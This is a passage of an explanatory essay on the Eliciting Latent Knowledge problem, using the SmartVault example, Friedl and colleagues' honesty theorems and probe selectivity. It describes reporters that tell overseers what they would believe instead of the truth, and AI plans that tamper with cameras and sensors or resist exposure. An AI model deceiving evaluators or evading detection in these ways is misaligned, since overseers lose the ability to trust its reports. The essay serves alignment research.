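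One of ARC's examples is a predictor that models the world as constantly changing physical fields. Its owner asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" Even if the predictor doesn't represent the chair as a lasting object, the reporter should answer yes if nobody has touched it. If somebody has secretly swapped it for an identical chair, it would be plainly wrong to answer that this one has been there all along. If somebody has replaced it one tiny piece at a time, people could argue about whether it is still the same chair, and ARC doesn't much mind how the reporter answers, as long as it doesn't report that nothing happened.

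Other examples fall outside the problem. If people believed that flu came from miasma, or bad air, while the predictor modelled viruses, ARC would not treat any answer about miasma as a decisive failure, because miasma is too vague a concept. The reporter also would not have to determine whether a strawberry that an AI built from scratch was really a strawberry.

ARC's standard is more lenient than linguistic probing's on borderline questions, since a reporter could get every one of them wrong and still pass. In linguistic probing, tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural counted as an error like any other.

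Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that plain questions would be enough to make a powerful AI safe to use. They reason that people mostly need the AI to keep them safe while they work out for themselves what they want. If it becomes debatable whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong, so the reporter doesn't need to be right about the debatable cases. They acknowledge that slow manipulation is the weak point, because people's views could drift a long way over the years without anything looking obviously wrong on any given day.

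### Honest and truthful answers

A thief might deceive the predictor as well as the owner. A reporter that then said the diamond was safe would be wrong, but it would not violate condition 4, because the predictor doesn't know any better. Friedl and colleagues made this distinction precise. They describe the real environment by a causal model $\mathcal{M}^*$ and the AI's beliefs about it by another causal model, $\mathcal{M}^A$. Suppose someone asks the AI for the value of a variable $Y$, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The answer $y$ is *truthful* if $Y = y$ in the real environment. It is *honest* if

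$$b(y) = \max_{v}\, b(v)$$

where $b(v)$ is the probability that $\mathcal{M}^A$ gives to the value $v$, taking into account everything the AI observes before it answers. In words, an honest answer is the AI's own best guess.

Friedl and colleagues use football referees to show how a call can be honest but false. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and occasionally repeats one of their mistakes. Nobody in the same position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but believes they took bribes and so disallows a valid goal. This referee had the information needed to make the right call but misjudged it.

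Theorem 4.1 of Friedl and colleagues gives conditions under which honest and truthful answers coincide. The AI must be *in a position to guess correctly*, which rules out the first referee. Whatever the AI observes, one value of $Y$ must be the most likely in the real environment, and that value must almost always be the true one. They show that this is equivalent to requiring that the observations determine $Y$ with probability 1. The AI must also be capable enough, which rules out the second referee.

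The proof relies on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt. An AI is *robustly capable* if it acts optimally however the environment shifts. As an AI approaches this ideal, its model $\mathcal{M}^A$ comes arbitrarily close to $\mathcal{M}^*$. Since $\mathcal{M}^*$ assigns the true value probability 1, $\mathcal{M}^A$ must assign it more than 50% once the AI is capable enough. The true value is then the AI's best guess, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

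The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best action depends on the state of the world and the AI's answer affects nothing except the reward it earns. These conditions allow for a weather reporter but not for a forecaster whose forecasts move the market. The theorem also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it does not cover a predictor that has no counterpart to "diamond".

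The first condition looks hard to meet in the SmartVault. The predictor receives some video and a list of planned actions, which often won't determine whether a thief will turn up. An honest reporter will then sometimes be wrong, and no change to the reporter can fix that. The definition also counts a best guess as honest, however uncertain it is. If the predictor gives the diamond a 51% chance of being there, the honest answer is a plain yes, which leaves out the 49% chance that it is gone. Friedl and colleagues define honesty for single answers because language models mostly make assertions without probabilities, and they note that a question about probabilities would need a different definition.

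Developers can reward true answers to questions they can check, and an AI earns the most reward on those questions by giving its honest best guess. But Friedl and colleagues prove that such training cannot guarantee that the AI stays honest on questions developers can't check.

### The two standards in symbols

Written in symbols, the two standards hardly resemble each other. In a linguistic study, a researcher fixes a model $M$ and a layer, which gives each input $x$ a representation $h_M(x)$. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the labelled sentences come from and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerable share of errors, a probe $f$ is good enough when

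$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(h_M(x)) = y\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon$$

Selectivity subtracts a second average of the same kind, so it doesn't change the form of the standard.

For ELK, let $T$ be a training method and let $R_{T,M}$ be the reporter that it produces for a predictor $M$. Let $\mathrm{OK}_M(x,Q)$ be the set of answers to question $Q$ in situation $x$ that $M$ does not clearly know to be worse than some other answer. The method solves ELK when

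$$\forall M \in \mathcal{P}\;\;\forall x\;\;\forall Q \in \mathcal{C}:\quad R_{T,M}(x,Q) \in \mathrm{OK}_M(x,Q)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ contains every predictor that training could plausibly produce and $\mathcal{C}$ contains every clear question. No distribution appears, so a rare failure counts as much as a common one. The order matters too. The researcher has to choose $T$ before knowing which predictor will turn up, although $T$ may then inspect that predictor and adapt to it.

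The formula sets two strong requirements, that the reporter work in every situation and that the method work for every predictor. The reasons for the two requirements differ, and a reader can accept one and doubt the other.

### Why averages fail under search

The demand about situations follows from how the owner uses the reporter. Say that a plan *fools* the reporter if the diamond would be gone, the predictor knows it, and the reporter says that the diamond is there. If a share $p$ of all plans do this and a planner examines $n$ independent plans, the chance that it comes across at least one of them is

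$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and 10,000 plans, the chance of meeting none is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.000045. At least one fooling plan therefore turns up with a probability of about 99.995%, and on average ten do. Making the reporter better helps, but a longer search cancels the improvement:

| Share of plans that fool the reporter | 100 plans | 10,000 plans | 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
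| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |

A planner that comes across such a plan may not choose it. Suppose that 10% of plans protect the diamond and that the reporter makes no other mistakes. It then approves 10.1% of all plans, and a planner that picked one of these at random would choose a fake, and lose the diamond, about 1% of the time. If the job is so hard that only 0.1% of plans work, half of the approved plans are fakes. But the SmartVault's planner picks the plan with the best-looking video, and a doctored camera can show a spotless room, while a real defence might leave a cracked pedestal on film. If the fakes rank first for this reason, the chance of losing the diamond approaches 99.995%.

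Real plans aren't independent, since planners usually try variations on whatever has scored well. If all the fooling plans are variations on one trick, the planner may never find that trick. But once it does, the high score will lead it to more plans that use the same trick.

Testing can't easily make up for a guarantee that holds only on average. To keep the chance of meeting a fooling plan among 10,000 plans down to 1%, the share of such plans must be no more than about one in a million. To be 95% confident of that from tests alone, the owner would need roughly three million test cases without a failure, and people can't label the cases that matter most.

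The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* treats this kind of situation as the clearest justification for assuming that things will go as badly as possible. It rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small fraction of possible actions would be disastrous. That argument works for actions drawn at random, but a powerful search can find the disastrous ones however rare they are. The SmartVault's planner could find them without any intent to deceive, just by selecting plans that score well.

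### The builder and the breaker

ARC's researchers test whether a method works for every plausible predictor by playing a game on paper. A *builder* proposes a training method. A *breaker* responds with a scenario, which describes how the predictor might work inside and a bad reporter that the method could then produce. The builder may ask for details and try to show that the scenario contradicts itself or that the method would produce a good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new scenario; otherwise, the builder has to propose a new method.

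The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a builder's proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The proposal targets the human simulator, the bad reporter that ARC worries about most, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. When two videos look the same, the human simulator gives the same answer for both, while an honest reporter's answers would sometimes differ. The breaker replies with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the video, then answers as if that world were the real one. Its answers vary enough to earn the reward, but they don't depend on where the diamond is.

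The breaker does not have to show that training would be likely to produce this odd reporter. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* allows any counterexample, "no matter how improbable". The breaker does have to argue that the predictor understands the question, that the answer is plainly wrong, and that the predictor knows this. The story must also be coherent. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a story about an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. When he looked more closely, he found it incoherent, because the AI's own computer is part of the world and no computer can simulate itself in that much detail. But a version in which the AI uses an unfamiliar and simpler model of the world seemed coherent, so he went back to looking for a better method.

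ARC hopes the game will end with either a method that nobody can break or a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of. If the builder proposed a linguistic probe and cited its 97% accuracy on held-out sentences, the breaker could quickly defeat it by describing a predictor for which the same procedure yields a human simulator.

### Why ARC demands so much

The argument from search doesn't justify the demand about predictors. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training a network, doesn't search for models that will harm anyone. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* makes this distinction, and its author admits to having confused the two cases until shortly before writing it. If half of the models that training might find were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one. The risk therefore depends on how common the bad models are, and a breaker's story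 in which one exists shows little about that.

ARC demands more mainly because nobody knows which predictors will be developed. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method suited to roughly human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, perhaps without much warning and before anyone can develop a replacement. A method that works for every plausible predictor would not depend on correctly guessing what future systems will be like.

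The essay compares this with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, whether or not one is likely to, because a scheme that is secure under this assumption is also secure under milder ones. The analogy holds only in part, because cryptographers can usually state exactly what an eavesdropper can do, whereas ARC has only a loose notion of a plausible predictor. Christiano concedes that this imprecision is a reason to be more sceptical of his approach than of ordinary theoretical research.

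He also expects the stricter problem to be easier to work on, if it has a solution. Thinking of one way a method could fail takes less time than finding out how it usually behaves. A researcher can also work with very simple imaginary predictors, since the method has to succeed on those too. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* also says that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than realistic ones.

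### Is the standard too strict?

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible because any method will fail under some conditions. In *My research methodology*, he put the chance of finding an alignment method that seems to survive every plausible story of failure at 25 to 50%. He describes the basis for his optimism as a mix of intuitions, drawn partly from experience with theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. For ELK, he put the chance of success at perhaps 50% in the 2021 report. By April 2022, after about nine months of work, his co-author Mark Xu thought it was maybe a third, according to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). By then, the ELK contest had drawn 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 for 32 of them.

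Another objection is that the breaker's predictors are unrealistic, because real networks are messy and unlikely to reason by tidy inference over a web of variables. Christiano and colleagues agree, but they expect a messy network to do some reasoning of this kind among other things. They also find it hard to see why a method that works on real networks should fail on a tidy one. Christiano points out that a messy network is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to consist entirely of such parts. This is a reasonable defence of simple test cases, but it would be weaker against a method that deliberately exploited some regularity of real networks, which an imaginary predictor need not share. One such method would be a probe that works because real networks happen to store facts about the world in a simple form.

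The strongest practical objection is that the hard cases may never arise. Perhaps reporters trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly. Or perhaps weaker AI systems, whose work people can still check, can solve the problem before anyone needs a solution. The Alignment Research Center doesn't deny either possibility, and wrote when it announced the prizes that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues reply that they would rather not rely on hope, and that the theory is useful even if it fails. Experimenters can use it to decide which failures to look for, and to find methods to try if the simple ones stop working.

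That is a good reason to study the worst case, but it doesn't justify rejecting a method that fails there. If the only alternative to a probe with a known theoretical counterexample is no probe at all, the owner of the SmartVault should probably use the probe and keep the search short.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that ELK leaves out the hardest part. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* quotes him as expecting an AI's abilities to jump suddenly, perhaps through something other than gradient descent, and its concepts to change faster than a reporter can follow. A reporter that did keep up would need to be so capable that people would have to worry about its honesty too. ARC's standard covers much of this in principle, since the breaker is supposed to propose predictors that people can't interpret. But the problem statement concerns a model that has finished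 training, and it doesn't obviously cover one that later reinvents its own concepts. Christiano and colleagues also began with predictors that only do inference, and said they couldn't tell whether this special case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its approach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent post that gives one researcher's view, describes a plan to estimate from a model's weights how often it would fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to occur, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This is a softer target than no failures at all, but the estimator must still work in the worst case. It has to withstand a model that training has shaped to look good, so it must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

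The same post raises a difficulty for anyone who studies a network only after training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a predictor's weights could be scrambled in this way, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such networks, but a breaker doesn't have to show this. The post concludes that to build probes that can withstand an adversary, researchers will have to watch the network while it learns, whereas linguistic probing starts with a network that has already been trained.

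## Why correct labels cannot separate truth from human belief

For Christiano and colleagues, the obvious first attempt at ELK is to train the reporter on easy episodes, in which a weak AI operates the SmartVault and people can spot any tampering. They find it plausible that the reporter would then answer honestly about harder episodes, because the predictor has already inferred what happened and the reporter only has to translate it. But even if the owner labels every episode correctly, a human simulator would also get every training question right.

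### Two models of the same room

To specify what each reporter does, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that B depends on A. For each variable, the net gives the probability of every value, given the values of the variables that point to it. Together, these probabilities determine how likely every complete state of the world is.

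The predictor's net has variables for the first part of the video, the planned actions and the second part of the video. It has many other variables in between, which could represent anything from the voltage on a wire to the position of an object. To make a prediction, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions at their actual values, computes the probabilities of all the other variables, and outputs those for the second part of the video.

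A person's net has different variables. One might be "Where is the diamond?", with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The person sees the whole video and the list of actions, infers the other variables from them, and answers a question by consulting the relevant variables.

ARC wants the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which converts the values of the predictor's variables into values for the person's variables. The predictor may have no variable for the diamond, only one for each point in space that records what is there. In that case, the direct translator searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the person's options covers that place. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and repeats the person's inference from them.

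The notation in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* makes the contrast compact. Let $s$ be a state of the world as people conceive of it, and let $O(s)$ be what they would observe in that state. $\mathrm{Answer}(q,p)$ is the right answer to question $q$ for someone whose beliefs about $s$ are the probabilities $p$. If $z$ is the predictor's internal state, $\omega(z)$ the observations it predicts, and $\tau$ the translation from its variables into human ones, the two reporters are

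$$R_{\text{direct}}(q,z) = \mathrm{Answer}\big(q,\; \tau(z)\big)$$

$$R_{\text{sim}}(q,z) = \mathrm{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega(z))\big)$$

Both use human concepts and both finish with the same step. They differ in where the beliefs come from.

Nobody has a general recipe for $\tau$. Christiano and colleagues say that they can't specify these functions precisely, or even show why they should exist, but they describe one artificial world, Conway's Game of Life, in which the translation is exact. This world is a grid of cells that are alive or dead, and simple rules determine which cells live at the next step. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain changes in these counts by positing objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. Each familiar object is a particular pattern of cells.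 If someone asks whether the diagonal mover is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories that have the mover's pattern there. The human simulator turns each history into counts, computes what a person would infer from them, and averages the results.

### One theft, two answers

Now suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond on its pedestal, and then takes the diamond. The screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nothing looks wrong.

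The predictor correctly forecasts that the video will show a diamond. Its other variables represent a screen in front of the lens and an empty pedestal. The direct translator uses the predictor's variables to locate the diamond in the thief's bag, sets the person's variable for the diamond's location to "inside a robber's pack", and answers that the diamond is gone.

The human simulator bases its answer on the predicted video. Suppose that, before watching, a person expects the diamond to stay safe in 95% of such episodes, to disappear in full view in 4.9%, and to disappear behind a perfect screen in 0.1%. The video rules out a theft in full view, so the probability that the diamond is safe becomes 0.95 divided by 0.951, or about 99.9%, and the human simulator answers that the diamond is there. This answer follows correctly from the video, but it doesn't use what the predictor inferred about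 the screen.

The table gives each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in several episodes.

| Episode | Owner's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief falls through a trapdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| The thief puts up a screen, which tears | No | No | No |
| The thief puts up a perfect screen | None | No | Yes |
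| The thief puts up a perfect screen, and the owner labels the episode anyway | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Both reporters match the labels on the three episodes that people understand. More episodes of the same kind would not distinguish them, because when a person understands an episode, the accurate label is the same as what the person believes. The training loss would be the same for both reporters, so gradient descent might find either one.

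### Mistakes in the labels

In the last row, the owner has labelled an episode without understanding it, so the direct translator's correct answer counts as an error and the human simulator scores higher. If a perfect screen fools the owner in 20 of 10,000 labelled episodes, the direct translator will match 99.8% of the labels and the human simulator 100%. Held-out labels contain the same sort of mistake, so a researcher who chose between the reporters by held-out accuracy would choose the human simulator.

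The discussion of *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* makes this point about predictable errors and adds another about wording. A true answer can be phrased in many ways, so a reporter that has to reproduce the labeller's phrasing has to model fairly well how the labeller thinks. A probe that outputs only yes or no at least avoids this problem. *A problem and three ideas* argues that the two reporters' losses probably have to be exactly equal, or training will favour the reporter that predicts what people would say. It proposes judging answers only when one is obviously worse than another.

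Christiano and colleagues suggest the same remedy, along with several others. An AI critic could point out how a labeller might be wrong, and the owner could drop any case that remained in doubt. The owner could also recheck or discard the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. The more data the reporter needs, the more careful the owner has to be. Producing a billion labels without a mistake requires an error rate below one in a billion, but if 10,000 labels are enough, a rate well below one in 10,000 will do. This favours small probes, which usually need few labels, although Christiano and colleagues expect an honest reporter to need many when the translation is complicated.

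Some researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have treated labelling errors as the core of the problem. Christiano and colleagues set these errors aside because removing all of them would only make the two reporters fit the labels equally well. If training already favoured the direct translator, a few errors would presumably not change that.

### Labels from the person who ran the vault

If the owner could correctly label some episodes that fool an observer, the labels would favor a probe that reports the truth over one that reports what a human would believe. A trusted person could produce such episodes by operating the vault, trying to deceive the people watching, and then labeling what really happened.

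An operator knows things that an observer doesn't. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator labels it as not working. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this episode wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

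But the breaker in ARC's game can describe a better simulator, one that reasons from the video with human concepts as well as possible. In effect, it simulates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. Perfect inference is impossible in general, because an operator could encrypt a message that no observer could decipher in a reasonable time. The simulator only needs to match the direct translator on the labelled episodes, though. If the predictor foresaw that the hacked camera would show a normal room, it must have identified the weakness, so the simulator can presumably identify it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator will also give the wrong answer.

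The two reporters give different answers later, when the vault's AI uses an attack that relies on something no person knows. ARC's example is an obscure fact about transistors that lets the AI corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. A human operator could have found this attack only by luck. The improved simulator, which has only human concepts, finds no sign of tampering and says that the diamond is safe.

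### More sensors and more experiments

People could also label more episodes correctly if they had more evidence. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes several ways to provide that evidence and claims only that each could fail.

The owner might install extra cameras and microphones that the predictor never has to predict, and show their recordings to the labellers. The reporter could then learn to predict what all the sensors recorded and output what a person would conclude from them. It might infer where the extra sensors are from the owner's past behaviour, and this needn't be much harder than simulating a person who sees one camera.

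A more ambitious plan is to train a model to predict any sensor's readings from a description of the sensor. A labeller could then ask what a microphone in the far corner would have picked up, even if there was no microphone there. But every sensor in the training data existed, so the model might reasonably treat the description of a nonexistent one as a false entry in the dataset, and predict whatever usually follows such an entry. Or the model might correctly predict that the AI would have found the microphone and tampered with it as well.

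The owner could also ask another AI to design an experiment that would expose any tampering, but the experiment can itself tamper with the room and so produce suspicious results where nothing was wrong. The length of the experiment does not reliably distinguish the two cases, even if revealing existing tampering seems likely to take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. In ARC's illustration, tampering that took $10N + 100$ steps takes $N$ steps to undo and reveal. Tampering that took 200 steps then takes 10 to reveal, which is much quicker than starting afresh. But tampering that took 2,100 steps takes 200 to reveal, while fresh tampering can take little more than 100, so by this measure the more heavily tampered room looks cleaner than an untouched one.

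Finally, people might recognize hidden tampering if it begins with the same steps as visible tampering. The breaker replies with an AI that first installs a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code chosen in advance. If anyone changes one action to make the tampering visible, the device shuts the AI down and no tampering occurs. ARC admits that this example is contrived, but a less extreme version, in which early actions prepare for particular later ones, seems quite possible.

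### AI help for human understanding

The improved simulator fails on attacks beyond human knowledge, so another approach is to extend that knowledge. AI assistants could run experiments, propose theories and explain the results to people, who would then understand more episodes and could label them correctly. Proposals such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges, aim to keep these assistants trustworthy. Christiano and colleagues assume that these proposals work perfectly, because they think the worst problem would remain even then.

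That problem is the amount of computation required, since ARC's problem statement allows only about as much as training the original predictor takes. Gradient descent can improve a predictor without anyone understanding the changes, while people and their assistants improve their picture of the world through steps they understand. The two processes are not guaranteed to acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes that proteins fold into, and Christiano and colleagues find it very plausible that a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does would take significantly more computation to train.

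The predictor may therefore still have information that people lack when the budget runs out. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person the budget could produce would match every label, but it would miss any tampering that depends on information that person lacks.

This counterexample depends on how much work it takes to explain what gradient descent has learned, which is an empirical question. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might refute it by showing that people with AI help can always keep up. Even if people can't, each improvement in human understanding shrinks the set of attacks that a simulator would miss.

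### Adopting the model that predicts best

If gradient descent learns faster than people do, perhaps people could adopt what it finds. *Imitative generalization* is a speculative proposal to do this. It searches through possible changes to a person's picture of the world for the one that would let the person, with AI help, make the best predictions. Roughly, it looks for

$$c^* = \arg\max_c \Big[\log P_H(c) + \sum_i \log P_H(v_i \mid u_i, c)\Big]$$

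where $c$ is a proposed change and $P_H(c)$ is how plausible people find it. In each training episode $i$, $u_i$ stands for the first part of the video and the actions, and $v_i$ for what the camera showed next. The sum rewards changes that would have led people to expect what happened. In practice a learned model has to estimate what people would predict after each change, since nobody could try them all.

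The hope is that the search will add to human knowledge without changing the familiar parts. People would learn how transistors behave and still know what a diamond is. They could then operate the vault with everything the predictor knows and label the results correctly.

In the worst case, the model that predicts best has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video very well but couldn't tell whether the diamond was in the room. The search might also find a model in which the word "diamond" refers to something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

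Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of basic things and properties someone uses to describe the world. The standard example is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. The example is useful, but they doubt that the mismatch will take this form, and if it did, the translation would probably be fairly easy to find. The AI could also use higher-level concepts than people do, and predict how a society will develop from principles that don't refer to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about a mismatch too messy to describe as higher or lower. When they wrote, researchers could recognize some of the structure inside large language models but couldn't understand much of the rest. Christiano and colleagues thought that the models might mostly use human concepts, but also that some of the models' thinking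 might be alien and have no short explanation.

Even then, people could study the finished model directly. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that simulates our universe, along with the software that turns it into video. People might need tens of thousands of years to work out the program from scratch, but only a few years to find which parts of the code they were given correspond to tables and chairs. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone saw it.

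Christiano and colleagues still want to know *how* people would recognize the right correspondence, for any model that training might produce. ARC calls the search for this correspondence *ontology identification*. Keeping only the proposed correspondences that agree with the labels on easy episodes would bring back the original problem, because a human simulator agrees with those labels too. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better labels would have to be combined with some other reason for training to prefer the direct translator.

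### Theorems about evaluators

Each time ARC's builder improves the labelling, the breaker describes a reporter that imitates the improved labelling. Friedl and colleagues turned this pattern into two theorems. They replace the human labeller with an *evaluator*, which could be a human, a sensor or another AI, and call the agent that imitates it an *evaluation simulator*. In their example, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the AI might learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. These predictions differ when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

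Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. Its premises are:

1. *The reward.* The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.
2. *A learnable mistake.* In some training situation, the answer that the evaluator will most probably give differs from the answer that is most probably true, given what the agent observes.
3. *Capability.* The agent gives the answers with the highest expected reward, and its model of the world is accurate enough that its own best guess is the true answer.
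4. *The environment.* It meets the conditions of their theorem on when honest and truthful answers coincide.

Every such agent is therefore dishonest. In the situation premise 2 describes, the agent believes one thing but expects the evaluator to say another, and it gets more reward for giving the evaluator's answer.

In symbols, if $o$ is what the agent observes, $E$ the evaluator's verdict and $Y$ the truth, a learnable mistake means that for some training distribution $\sigma$

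$$\arg\max_y P_\sigma(E = y \mid o) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y P_\sigma(Y = y \mid o)$$

So a mistake has to be more likely than not before the wrong answer scores higher, at least for a yes-or-no question. If the engineer misses a certain kind of bug 90% of the time, an AI that detects the bug scores 0.9 on average by calling the code correct and 0.1 by calling it faulty. If the engineer misses it 40% of the time, calling the code faulty scores 0.6, so the honest answer is still the better one. Less frequent mistakes can still distort a probe that outputs probabilities. If it were trained in the usual way on labels that are wrong 40% of the time, it would learn to report a 60% chance of a bug even if the model's own estimate was 100%.

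The word "every" also depends on a strict definition of capability. The direct translator that matched 99.8% of the owner's labels doesn't count as capable, because another reporter scores slightly higher. Training that stops a little short of the maximum score could still produce that translator. The proof also establishes dishonest answers only where the evaluator makes predictable errors. An agent that had learned those errors and was otherwise honest would score just as well in training as one that simulated the evaluator everywhere.

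### When the labels are perfect

Theorem 5.2 concerns the owner who never mislabels anything, and has these premises:

1. *The reward.* As before, the agent earns 1 for matching the evaluator's best guess.
2. *No mistakes in training.* On every training distribution, the evaluator's most probable verdict is also the most probable truth.
3. *A mistake elsewhere.* On at least one distribution outside training, it isn't.
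4. *Indifference.* The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are fully capable on the training distributions. For all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The conclusion is that training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

To prove it, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of saying what is most probably true with the goal of matching the evaluator. By premise 2, the same answers are best for both goals throughout training. An agent that aims to match the evaluator therefore gets a perfect score, and by premise 4 the training strategy may produce such an agent. By premise 3, there is a situation outside training where that agent will give the evaluator's wrong answer even though it knows the answer is wrong. The agent has kept its abilities but misapplied them, which Friedl and colleagues call *goal misgeneralisation*.

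The theorem shows that the result may be a simulator, but not how likely that is. It would hold even if the chance were one in a million. Like a story from ARC's breaker, it means only that we can't be certain of avoiding one.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Once we accept that training could produce any agent with a perfect score, we only need to know that the simulator is one of them. Real training is unlikely to favour all these agents equally, since gradient descent finds some solutions much more readily than others. The paper's abstract goes further than the theorem by extending the result to every strategy that uses feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour. Such a strategy can still favour honest agents if gradient descent happens to find them first. However, developers can't rely on this if they don't know which agents the strategy favours, and the theorem defines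 indifference in terms of what developers know.

Friedl and colleagues again assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. This assumption strengthens the result in one respect, because correct labels do not guarantee honesty even when translating between the agent's model and the developers' is trivial. They note that if a question concerns something with no counterpart in the agent's model, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

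### Why this leaves room for probes

In this formalism, an agent is a rule that assigns a way of answering to each situation it might face. Training is described in terms of answers and rewards, without reference to activations. So the theorems don't show that developers who inspect a model's activations must fail, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use interpretability methods to provide feedback. The Alignment Research Center had reached a similar view by the time of its contest. It suspected that nobody could solve ELK just by getting better data, and that the training loss would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. It left open a possible exception for schemes that make gaming the loss too demanding for a reporter.

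Reading activations doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the activations also contain the predicted video, and a probe fitted to the labels could learn to rely on it. With perfect labels, a probe that reads the diamond's location and a probe that reads what a person would believe fit the labels equally well, just as the two reporters did.

However, developers who can see inside the model can look for evidence other than labels. If they change the predictor's variables for the diamond's location but leave the predicted video as it is, the direct translator's answer will change and the human simulator's won't. They can run this comparison without knowing what happened in the vault, but they do need to know which variables to change.

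The difficulty depends on how the predictor represents the diamond. If a single neuron (one of the numbers in the representation) tracks whether the diamond is there, Christiano and colleagues think people could find it by inspection, or by training a reporter limited to a few neurons. They note that there might also be a neuron for "a person would think the diamond is there", which people might be able to identify from its connections to other neurons. If the diamond's presence is instead a complicated function of millions of neurons, a flexible enough reporter could construct whatever pattern the researchers were looking for, whether or not the predictor used it.

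## Why a selective probe can still report human belief

A probe can be selective and still report what people would believe. Selectivity seems like a natural test for a reporter too, because Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to expose probes flexible enough to construct their own answers.

### What selectivity establishes

The argument from selectivity has four steps:

1. The labels of a control task are random, so the language model can't have learned them in advance. As Hewitt and Liang put it, only the probe itself can learn them.
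2. If probes of a certain design do badly on the control task, probes of that design are bad at memorizing labels.
3. A probe of the same design does well on the real task.
4. It can't have done so by memorizing alone, so the representation must contain something that predicts the real labels.

Step 4 doesn't specify what that something is. In a study of parts of speech this rarely matters, because anything that predicts the tags across ordinary text is close to what the researcher wanted. It matters in the SmartVault because where the diamond is and where a person watching the video would believe it is are very different things, yet both predict the labels on easy scenes.

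One representation can plausibly encode both what is true and what a person believes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes trained on a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. The model read a story and a statement about it. Each statement had two labels, one for whether it fitted the whole story and one for whether the main character would believe it. Linear probes could predict either label, and on some heads a single probe could distinguish all four combinations. A story character isn't the same as an owner watching a doctored video, but the model had both kinds of information in a form that a very simple probe could read. The probes could separate the two because they were trained on labels for both.

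### Two probes with the same score

Suppose the owner trains linear probes on the predictor's activations in 10,000 scenes that people fully understand, so that truth and human belief agree in every one. The owner also needs a control task with random labels. No probe can predict random labels for items absent from its training data, so the labels must depend on a feature that recurs across scenes. If each scene takes place in one of several hundred vault layouts, the owner can toss a coin for each layout and use the result to label every scene with that layout. Linear probes get 55% of these labels right on held-out scenes, a little better than guessing.

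Suppose one linear probe reads the diamond's location and another reads what a person would conclude from the video, and each gets 98% right on held-out scenes. A single control serves both, because the control is a fresh probe of the same design trained on the coin tosses. It gets 55% right, so both probes have a selectivity of 43. Selectivity therefore can't distinguish two equally accurate probes of the same design, even when one reports the truth and the other reports human belief.

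A stronger AI then runs the vault for 1,000 more scenes, and 50 of them contain thefts that nobody could detect from the video. Ignoring all other errors, the results are:

| | Truth probe | Belief probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy held-out scenes | 98% | 98% |
| Control accuracy | 55% | 55% |
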